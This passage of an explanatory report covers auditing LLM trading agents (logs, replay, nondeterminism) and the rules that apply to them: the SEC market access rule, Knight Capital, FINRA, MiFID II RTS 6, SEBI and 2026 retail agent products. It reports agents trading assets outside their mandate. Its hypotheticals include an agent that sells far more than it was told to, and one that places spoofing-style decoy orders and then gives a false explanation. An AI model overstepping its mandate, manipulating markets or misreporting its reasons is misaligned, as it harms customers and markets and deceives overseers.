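Naja and colleagues describe this as the only case where an agent did something its mandate didn't permit. But their log contains 165 positions in the cryptocurrencies XRP and LTC, which weren't on the declared list of assets. None of the five tests checks positions against that list. Either the agents traded assets they shouldn't have, or the list was out of date, and an audit should establish which.

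The remaining four tests examine whether the choice of assets explains the agents' results:

- Each agent earned 40–48% of its gains from a single asset, but it was a different asset each time.
- Giving every agent the same mix of assets didn't change their ranking.
- Removing one asset at a time never changed the best agent's profit into a loss. It did for the breakout agent, when the asset was either Dogecoin or solana.
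- A statistical adjustment for the assets traded left the gap between the best and worst agents almost the same, at about 0.88 percentage points per trade. However, this gap wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

These tests are more informative about the models, which chose what to trade and in which direction. Good discipline did not produce profits. The momentum agent passed the tests on losses but lost an average of 0.04% per trade, and it would have lost money even if every losing trade had closed exactly at its stop.

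An accident in August shows how much the discipline depended on the software. From 13 to 25 August, while the company moved its infrastructure, a configuration setting switched off the stops and profit targets, and other processes closed 30 positions. The returns on the breakout agent's individual trades add up to a gain of 9.9 percentage points with those 30 trades and a loss of 4.7 without them, so its overall profit came from a period when its rules weren't running.

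To learn whether a model follows rules, an auditor needs a record of its proposals from before the executor checks them. On the DGrid AI platform, the executor blocked 87 proposals that would not appear in a record of completed trades. Those trades could all have complied with the limits even if the model had ignored them, because the executor checked each proposal first.

### Public trades with no known author

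Cryptocurrency agents seem easier to audit because many trade on public blockchains, where anyone can see a wallet's transactions. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined what these records show. From more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI label, they chose ten investment agents for closer study based on size and variety, so the results aren't representative of the whole market.

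Of the ten, only three actively traded pooled funds. Two placed money in passive investments, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four had public wallet addresses, but the researchers couldn't confirm for any of these whether software was trading by itself or a person was approving the transactions. A blockchain shows that the holder of a wallet's key authorised a transaction, but not whether that holder is a program or a person.

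A framework's open-source code doesn't show whether a particular agent can trade. ElizaOS, a popular framework for building agents, publishes its code, but trading depends on optional add-ons, and outsiders can't see which ones an agent uses. People had launched over 17,000 agents on another framework, Virtuals Protocol, by September 2025, but its team told researchers that few had advanced trading abilities.

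Yu and colleagues also had to infer trades from daily changes in each wallet's balance. With this method, a gift of tokens looks like a purchase, and a purchase followed by a sale on the same day may not show up, so reconciliation requires the individual transactions.

Even a full audit of the agent's wallet might not show how investors did. Many people bought a token associated with an agent, but the token didn't entitle them to a share of the agent's funds. In the latest figures for 11 such projects, the agents' funds were up $34.3 million, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the agents' tokens were down $191.7 million.

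The researchers suggest several ways to prove that an agent made its own trades. One is a signed record that connects each decision to its transaction. The signature can show that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but a person could still have written the decision. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer chip, offers stronger evidence because it can certify which program ran inside it.

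### What the log must hold

An investigator who wants to reconstruct a decision needs more than a list of trades. The following table combines the records kept or recommended in several of these studies:

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The full system prompt, including the company's template and the client's mandate |
| Input | The exact request sent to the model, with all market data, news and earlier messages |
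| Tools and memory | Every tool's description, every call and its result, and every change to the agent's memory |
| Model | The name requested, the name returned, the version, the provider and the settings sent |
| Answer | The model's complete text before any software interprets it, plus errors and repeated attempts |
| Executor | The proposed order, the limits in force, the result of each check and any change to the order |
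| Execution | Order number, time, quantity, price, fees and the reason for closing a position |
| Account | Cash and holdings before and after, with the prices used to value them |
| Outside events | Breakdowns, changes to settings and any action by a person |
| Report | Everything the agent told the client about the trade |

In the Lobstar Wilde case, a log of the agent's memory and its requests to the model could have settled whether Pash's explanation was right. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes software that records this information while keeping the recorder hidden from the agent.

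The order numbers also make explanations easier to check. Xia and colleagues recommend that an agent's explanation of a past trade cite the order and a saved copy of the market data from that moment. If the agent claims it waited because the gap between buying and selling prices was wide, the auditor can look up the gap in that copy.

Logging has to cover the model's complete inputs as well as its answers from the first day. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) reports on an agent that managed a simulated $100,000 for 102 trading days from 8 April 2026. Its developers stored the model's answers for all 1,632 calls but began storing complete inputs only on 12 April, so an investigator can't see everything the model was given for earlier decisions.

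A detailed log can still be wrong. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) treats it as a separate question whether a record preserves the actions that actually ran. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives examples from his experiments at IBM, in which agents handled invented compliance alerts and data errors. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the log didn't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. A trading system could make the same mistake by recording "hold" whenever it can't read the model's answer.

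His logs also recorded the temperature as 0 for the Claude models, although the software never sent them a temperature setting and they ran on the provider's default. A log should therefore record the request that was sent, not the settings the developer meant to send.

Developers often protect logs with a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Tian and colleagues used hashes to confirm that every indexed record of a cryptocurrency round matched its entry in the platform's database. This check detects accidental changes, but not errors that were already in the file when the hash was calculated. It also gives little protection against the company itself, which could change a record and recalculate its hash. Sending each day's hashes to someone outside the company would make such a change much harder to hide.

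### Why running the model again may give a different order

With a complete log, an auditor can rerun the agent's software using the model's stored answer instead of calling the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, calls this a mocked replay. In the worked example, the stored answer would again lead to a purchase of 100 units, a fee of $6.20 and $3,793.80 in cash. If the replay produced another figure, the auditor would know the fault was in the software or the log. The auditor could also add a 40% cash limit to the executor and confirm that it now rejects the order.

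Calling the model again shows what it would do now, which may differ from what it did originally. *NovaFabric* states, "Re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment." The model might buy a different amount this time, such as 96 units, or none.

*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a provider can silently update a model whose name has no dated version. The name that the provider returns may not help much to identify the version, since Tian and colleagues received several different names when they requested a single DeepSeek model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) points out that once the provider retires a model, nobody can exactly reproduce its recommendations.

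Even an unchanged model can give different answers at a temperature of 0, because of the rounding differences described earlier. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, names the changing load on the provider's computers as the main cause. The customer can't see the other requests that make up this load, so the customer's logs can't record them.

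A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid this problem by using Thinking Machines' published code, which makes the model's results independent of how many requests the machines process at once.

With a hosted model, the auditor can repeat the request many times to estimate how likely the original order was. If the model doesn't make the purchase in any of 50 attempts, the true probability could still be as high as 5.8%, assuming nothing else has changed, so the original order may have been an unusual result. The provider may also have updated the model since. Failure to reproduce the order is a reason to examine the log more closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone falsified it.

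The number of repeats affects how consistent an agent appears. Khatchadourian gives the example of a model that chooses one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The probability that all runs agree is 73% for three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³) but only 43% for eight. An auditor comparing two agents should therefore repeat each case the same number of times for both.

An auditor who compares only an agent's decisions can also miss differences in its behaviour. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. One problem involved a trade with a negative price. The agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but called the tool for alerting a person only in the first.

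## What do trading rules require, and who answers for the agent?

A complete trace can show where a bad trade went wrong, but not who has to pay for it or who should have prevented it. Suppose a customer connects an agent to a brokerage account and tells it to "trim the technology shares a little". The agent sells all of them, and the next week the shares rise 20%. The customer wrote the instruction, one company ran the model, perhaps another wrote the software around it, and the broker accepted the order. The agent can't pay a fine or compensation because it isn't a legal person.

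Existing rules put most duties on brokers and trading firms. Regulators wrote these rules for coded algorithms, and some work just as well for an agent that follows a prompt. Others depend on a firm being able to inspect its trading program and knowing when the program changes.

### The US market access rule

The most important US rule is Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade securities on an exchange or similar venue, or that let customers trade there under the firm's identifier. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), these firms need controls designed to:

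- reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates
- keep out anyone the firm hasn't authorised, and block customers from trading securities they aren't allowed to trade
- send reports of completed trades immediately to the staff who watch for misconduct.

The firm must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It can assign some of the regulatory checks by contract, but only to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer and is better placed to carry them out. The firm remains responsible for the checks it assigns. It must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

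These duties are the same whether a person, a formula or a language model chose the order. In each case, software can reject a $50,000 purchase from an account with $10,000. The rule requires the broker to enforce certain hard limits. A limit in the agent's prompt doesn't satisfy this requirement, and neither does one in an executor that only the agent's developer controls. The SEC's staff do let brokers use risk tools from independent companies, according to the National Law Review.

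Checking for duplicate orders takes more care with an agent. If the connection fails after an agent places an order, the agent may get no confirmation that the order arrived and may send it again. The repeat looks the same as a deliberate second order. The executor can tell them apart by numbering each decision and accepting each number only once.

The sale of the technology shares would pass all these checks, because the customer owned the shares and the price and size were plausible. The rule limits the harm that orders can do to the broker and the market, but it doesn't require a broker to check whether the customer wanted a trade. It also covers only securities, so it generally doesn't apply to an agent that trades bitcoin.

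### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC first enforced the rule in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case involving ordinary code. Knight, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' parent orders into smaller ones. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

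In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August, orders with the switch turned on reached the eighth server, which ran Power Peg. Because Power Peg no longer had a working counter, it kept sending orders after the parent orders had been filled.

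Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

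Anyone who had read all the code on all eight servers could have predicted this. So a system can be fully predictable in principle and still surprise its owner, which is a fair reply to people who think language-driven agents are uniquely dangerous.

The SEC's case against Knight was about missing controls. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders when the account went over it. Knight's main risk monitor displayed positions only after the trades, and the person watching had to remember the limits. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

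Knight paid $12 million to settle. The SEC called the violations willful, which here means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. A broker whose agent places bad orders would therefore gain little by arguing that the model's behaviour was unexpected. The SEC would ask whether the broker's controls were reasonably designed to catch such orders. Wang and Saxena checked seven published agent designs and found that none enforced a position limit outside the model, so a firm that used one of them would have to add such controls first.

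Knight could have had a second person check the installation, and the SEC points out that this person could have noticed the missed server. A trading firm whose agent runs on a hosted model can't make that check, because the provider installs the updates.

### Guidance from FINRA and the rules in Europe

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) requires its member firms to supervise their trading. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) suggests how to do this for algorithms. Firms should review and approve material changes to code, keep old versions, try new strategies on a small scale and be able to switch an algorithm off quickly. They should also have testers who are independent of the developers.

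The notice recommends a short description of each strategy, so that supervisors can understand its purpose without reading the code. A language-driven agent already has such a description, since its mandate is in ordinary language. But if the description of a coded algorithm is too vague, a supervisor can read the code, whereas the agent may have no statement of its strategy more detailed than the mandate.

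FINRA also expects firms to prevent patterns of *self-trades*, in which a firm's own orders accidentally trade with each other. This applies to orders from one algorithm or from related ones, while trades between unrelated strategies are generally legitimate. Suppose a firm runs a value investor and a momentum trader on the same model, perhaps with mostly the same prompt, and one often buys what the other sells. The 2015 guidance has no test for whether a shared model or prompt makes the two agents related, so a cautious firm would have its executor block trades between them.

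In the European Union, Article 17 of a law called MiFID II requires investment firms to have effective controls over algorithmic trading. The definition covers any trading in which a computer algorithm decides such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement. An investment firm's language-driven agent fits it easily. The details are in a technical standard known as RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, as the glossary entry FCA's *MiFID RTS 6* confirms. (The FCA is the UK's Financial Conduct Authority.)

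These are the duties in RTS 6 that matter most for agents:

| Duty | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Set out clear lines of accountability for its trading algorithms |
| Outsourcing | Remain fully responsible for software it buys in, and understand it well enough to comply |
| Testing | Test that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets |
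| Conformance testing | Check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems |
| Controlled deployment | Set limits in advance on assets, orders, positions and trading venues |
| Change records | Record when each material change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel all its waiting orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Generate alerts within five seconds of a problem |
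| Self-assessment | Review and validate its systems every year |

Ordinary software can do the monitoring and enforce the deployment limits. Giving the monitoring to another language-driven system would be a mistake, because such systems can take minutes to decide. The other technical duties are harder to apply to a prompt and a hosted model.

### What counts as a material change?

When a firm changes a coded algorithm, someone who understands the program can compare the old and new code and judge whether the difference matters. With a prompt, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In DX Terminal Pro, moving one sentence about fees made the agents mention fees far more often in their reasoning.

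A firm could instead define a material change by its effect. It would run the agent in the same test markets before and after each change to the prompt, model, settings or tools. If the agent's decisions differed clearly more than they do between two runs of the same version, the firm would treat the change as material and have someone approve it. The firm has to choose the threshold itself, because neither RTS 6 nor FINRA's notice specifies one.

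An agent's memory complicates this. If the agent writes notes each day that influence its trades the next day, its instructions keep changing without anyone editing them. Asking a manager to approve every note would defeat the purpose of automation. The firm could instead approve rules for what the agent may store, then test the agent with typical and extreme notes.

A silent update by the provider is the hardest case. RTS 6 requires the firm to record the date of a material change, its nature, and the people who made and approved it. With a silent update, nobody at the firm approved the change, and the firm might know only the day its own tests began to give different results. Under the outsourcing rule, the firm can't blame the provider for the gap in its records, so if it can't keep the model on a fixed version, it should at least get a contractual promise of notice.

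FINRA also regulates the people who make these changes. In 2016, it proposed that anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm must register as a securities trader. The SEC (2016) published the proposal in February, and FINRA announced the SEC's approval in June. If a portfolio manager at a brokerage changes an agent's mandate from "You are a value investor" to "You are a momentum trader", the manager would probably need to register, because the edit completely changes the strategy even though no programmer was involved. A retail customer who makes the same edit isn't covered, because the rule applies only to people who work for or with a member firm.

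### What the tests can prove

The conformance test under RTS 6 checks whether an algorithm's orders interact with the exchange's system as intended and whether the algorithm processes the exchange's data correctly. It does not check whether an agent follows its instructions, although the name may suggest that. A language-driven agent can pass easily because its executor produces the actual messages, and even the order to sell every technology share would conform fully.

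The broader duty to test that an algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended way is harder to meet, because with a language model a firm can only estimate how often this happens. After 300 clean tests, the agent might still misbehave in up to 1% of similar decisions. RTS 6 doesn't set an acceptable rate. A firm could reasonably accept 1% for small purchases that a person reviews the same day, but that rate would be reckless for orders that could empty an account.

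RTS 6 also requires algorithms to keep working in stressed markets. The firm has to test its systems with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. It can run this test on its own executor, but it can't reproduce the load on a model provider whose other customers all send requests during the same crash. So it should assume that the model will sometimes be unavailable and test what happens to open orders when the model doesn't respond.

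The annual self-assessment can also become outdated before the next one is due. If the firm validates its agent in January and the provider replaces the model in March, the report describes a system that is no longer trading. The firm would still meet the annual requirement, but it would know little about its current agent unless it also ran the short daily tests described earlier.

### Stopping an agent

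The kill function is one of the easier duties to fulfil, because cancelling orders doesn't depend on the model. But the agent may place the cancelled orders again on its next turn. To stop it, the executor must also refuse its new orders, or the broker must withdraw the agent's access to the account.

Stopping a trading agent can create a new risk. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of shares and is about to sell $1 million of futures to protect them from a market fall. If someone stops it between the two trades, the firm holds unprotected shares. A person then has to decide whether to finish the hedge or sell the shares, and should have instructions for this in advance. The SEC criticised Knight Capital for having no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

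### Who can supply the record?

When a firm runs its own agent, it can store most of the trace that an auditor needs. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs and track which version of a model they used and when. The firm can keep the logs itself, but it depends on the provider for the exact model version.

The record is more scattered when a customer connects an outside agent to a broker. The broker has the orders, the results of its checks and the executions. The customer's chat app or computer holds the mandate and the conversation, and the AI provider may have the full text that the model received. According to Finder, under Robinhood's terms, customer data leaves Robinhood's environment when it reaches the AI provider, and the provider's own terms then apply.

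Robinhood's support staff can reportedly compare the instruction an agent received with what the agent did. If they can see the customer's original words, they could discover that an agent told to "trim a little" sold everything. If they can see only the order the agent sent to Robinhood, they would find no discrepancy, because Robinhood sold what the agent told it to sell.

A broker could require each connected agent to send a copy of the customer's mandate and the model's stated version with every order. The agent's software might supply the wrong text, but an investigator would have a dated copy to compare with the customer's own. The broker would also receive more of the customer's private conversation.

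### India's black boxes

In a February 2025 circular, India's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), divided the algorithms that companies offer to retail investors into two classes. An algorithm is a *white box* if the provider discloses the logic and users can replicate it, and a *black box* if users don't know the logic and can't replicate it.

A company that offers a black box must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If it changes the logic, it must register the algorithm again.

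Coded algorithms that meet the disclosure part of SEBI's test usually meet the replicability part too, because anyone with the full rules can run them. But even if the provider of a language-driven agent published the full prompt, users might still get different trades, as Zhang and colleagues did when they repeated their Bitcoin test. Under a strict reading, such an agent is a black box however much its provider discloses.

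Conversely, a company could run an open model on its own machines, with software that makes the model give the same answer to the same input every time. Other people could then replicate every trade, but no one could read the reason for it in the model's billions of numbers. An agent that writes a trading program in advance fits SEBI's white box class better, as long as the company publishes the program and the model is not used after writing it.

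The duty to register again after a change in logic would also be hard to apply to black-box agents. If an unannounced model update counts as new logic, a company could have to register a change it doesn't know about. SEBI's rule therefore gives Indian companies a strong reason to use fixed model versions. It also makes a registered company responsible for a black-box agent, though it doesn't make the agent more predictable.

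### Who intended the manipulation?

Some trading offences depend on what a person wanted or believed. In *spoofing*, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others. For example, someone who wants to buy shares cheaply might first offer 50,000 for sale. Other traders see the large offer and lower their prices, and the spoofer then buys shares from them and cancels the offer. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so a cancellation alone doesn't prove spoofing.

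FINRA's 2015 notice cites two rules of this kind. One lets a firm publish an offer only if it believes the offer is genuine. The other forbids making a series of purchases at rising prices to create a false impression of the market.

Prosecutors can look for intent in the design of a coded algorithm. A US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015, after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted orders that worked as decoys. The code also showed when the program would cancel those orders.

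Suppose instead that a customer tells an agent to "buy 10,000 shares as cheaply as you can", and the agent starts placing large sell orders and cancelling them. If the customer had asked for decoy orders, or a developer had put the tactic in the system prompt, the instruction would be good evidence against that person. But if nobody mentioned the tactic, it may be that no person had the purpose the offence requires. The agent's explanation won't establish why it placed the orders, since a model can write "adjusting to market conditions" when that wasn't the cause.

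A tester could run the agent on the same market many times, with and without the instruction to buy. If it places and cancels large sell orders in 80 of 100 runs with the instruction but only 10 of 100 without it, the cancelled orders are probably related to the purchase. This would be useful evidence about how the agent works, but it wouldn't prove that the customer wanted the false orders.

Test results could change the customer's legal position. Someone who sees them and keeps using the agent knows what it does, and US courts often accept recklessness as a sufficient state of mind for securities fraud. Firms that believe ignorance is safer may therefore avoid testing. But a firm that never tests an agent with market access also risks being found to have supervised it badly.

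Regulators can avoid having to prove intent in two ways. They can charge the broker or trading firm with failing to supervise. The market access rule requires controls designed to ensure compliance with all the relevant trading rules, and the SEC didn't have to show that anyone at Knight wanted to send a bad order. They can also define the offence by its effect. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and the definition doesn't require proof of intent.

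An offence defined by the effect of the orders covers the decoy orders no matter who thought of them. It can also make an honest customer liable who had no reason to expect them. A regulator could set a lighter penalty for that customer and a heavier one for a firm that ignored its own test results.

### The retail products of 2026

Until this year, these questions mainly concerned professional firms and hobbyists. In 2026, several US companies began letting ordinary customers use AI to trade. The table is based on Finder's reading of the companies' disclosures:

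| Product | Launch | How it trades | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Agents | 31 March | Agents work inside Public's own system | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| Robinhood, Agentic Trading | 27 May | Customer connects an outside agent | Separate account, a notification for every trade, and the option to disconnect |
| Coinbase for Agents | 11 June | Agent trades from a separate sub-account | Customer limits the money, the size of trades and the permitted assets |
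| SoFi, Composer | Late June | Software follows rules that the customer sets in advance | Customer can backtest the rules before turning them on |

These products need different kinds of supervision. Composer appears closer to a rule-based algorithm, even when AI helped write the strategy, so a customer can test the finished rules. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that Robinhood's customers can connect agents from other companies through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface. Robinhood therefore may not know how an agent makes its decisions.

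Robinhood's main safeguard is a separate account for the agent. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) explains that the agent can use only the money in that account. If a customer with $100,000 puts $2,000 there and the agent simply buys shares, it can't lose more than 2% of the customer's money, whatever the model does. But the notification for each trade arrives after the trade is done, so it can only help the customer prevent later mistakes. Webull's product connects agents directly to the customer's main account, so it lacks this separation.

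All five companies' terms leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer. Robinhood describes connected agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit, and its customers accept all the risk of the agents' trades. Public makes customers responsible for checking their instructions before they activate an agent. Coinbase has similar terms even for Coinbase Advisor, a separate product that is registered as an investment adviser and has a fiduciary duty to act in its customers' interest. Advisor asks for the customer's approval before every action.

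Customers can't rely on the industry's compensation scheme either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if a brokerage fails and assets are missing. It doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice.

### What a disclaimer can and can't do

Robinhood's statement about supervision concerns only the agent, not its orders, which the market access rule covers. A broker could check every order against the account's limits without knowing anything about the agent's model. If it failed to do so, the disclaimer wouldn't protect it, because US securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with the SEC's rules.

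The duty may also fall on another company, one the customer may never have heard of. Knight received the 212 orders from other brokers, whose customers had placed them, and was responsible because it sent them on to the exchanges. The controls of the firm that sends an agent's orders to the exchange are the last check on them.

A broker may owe the customer more than these checks, depending partly on who chose the investment. The US rule Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a security or strategy. If the customer picks an outside agent and the agent picks the shares, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. That argument would be weaker if the broker had promoted a particular agent or suggested a mandate.

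The developer's position is also uncertain. US law generally treats someone as an investment adviser if their business is advising others about securities for pay. A company that charges a monthly fee for a ready-made "value investor" agent seems to fit this description better than one that sells access to a general chatbot. But the chatbot may make the same trades if the customer writes the mandate.

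The customer with the technology shares would have a weak claim with most of these products. The terms put the loss on the customer, the order was within the broker's limits, and "a little" has no exact meaning. If the instruction had been to sell no more than 10%, the customer could at least prove the mistake. If the customer had set a 10% limit in the broker's software and the broker had failed to enforce it, the claim would be much stronger.

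### The letter to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to clear up these uncertainties. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, argued that brokers' disclaimers make it unclear who is legally responsible. They also objected that AI companies have largely operated outside securities regulation, even though their systems make investment decisions for the public.

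The letter contained 13 questions. Several were about specific safeguards, such as whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding and order size, transaction logs or a process for disputes. The lawmakers also asked:

- whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's obligations to the customer
- when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser
- whether agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades
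- whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on false or manipulated information
- whether it needs new powers from Congress.

They urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in tools that predict or influence investors' behaviour. The SEC had withdrawn it in June 2025. A conflict could arise if, for example, an agent favoured certain funds and its developer earned money when customers bought them.

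The lawmakers requested answers by 31 July. The personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026) reported in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* that it had found no public reply by 13 August. Finder hadn't found one either when it reviewed the companies' terms. The SEC may have answered privately. The letter was a request for information, and its signatories are in the minority party, so they have little power to compel a response.

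### Do technology-neutral rules suffice?

Atkins had set out his general view before the letter. In March, he told a meeting of US financial regulators that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, posted in May, Atkins (2026) called it a mistake to think AI needs an entirely new set of rules. He said the SEC wouldn't dictate which models firms use, because rules built around today's technology would become outdated.

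He also acknowledged that opaque models make decisions harder to understand and that errors could spread quickly if many firms use the same tools. He responded that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy".

FINRA takes much the same position. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists agents that execute trades among the types that firms are beginning to explore. Ruppert warns that agents may exceed their authority and may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes. But he states that the post creates no new requirements and that existing rules continue to apply. The law firm Debevoise had reached a similar conclusion in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025).

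European regulators have also preferred existing rules. In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told firms that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The UK's FCA announced in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing frameworks. Both statements came before the US retail products of 2026, so neither covers a customer who brings an outside agent to a broker.

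Brokers have mostly argued for giving agents access. Finder reports that Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told CNBC that "every capability a human can do will be available to an AI agent". Coinbase compares its product to handing the agent a gift card instead of full access to an account. Brokers can reasonably argue that if customers are already allowed to make bad trades themselves, brokers shouldn't have to judge every decision a customer delegates. But a person who misreads an instruction usually does so once, while the same fault in a popular agent can affect thousands of accounts.

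Technology-neutral rules work best for limits on orders, because the broker can enforce those limits without understanding the model. They work less well when responsibility depends on who "deployed" the tool. A fund that runs its own agent clearly deployed it. But when a customer connects an outside agent through a broker's interface, the broker, the developer and the customer can each say that one of the others deployed it. The SEC could resolve much of this uncertainty by answering the lawmakers' question about brokers' obligations, without writing a rule about language models.

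Atkins cites the SEC's handling of electronic trading systems as a precedent for waiting and then acting. When these systems spread in the 1990s, the SEC dealt with them case by case for several years before it wrote a framework. That approach gives regulators time to learn, but early customers bear the losses in the meantime.

Correlated errors are harder to fit into the existing rules. The market access rule requires each broker to set limits for its own customers and for itself. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each agent sold about $30,000 of shares after the false headline, an ordinary amount for one account. If 400 such agents used 20 brokers, each broker would see about 20 customers sell a combined $600,000. All 20 brokers could comply with the rule while their customers' agents together crashed the price.
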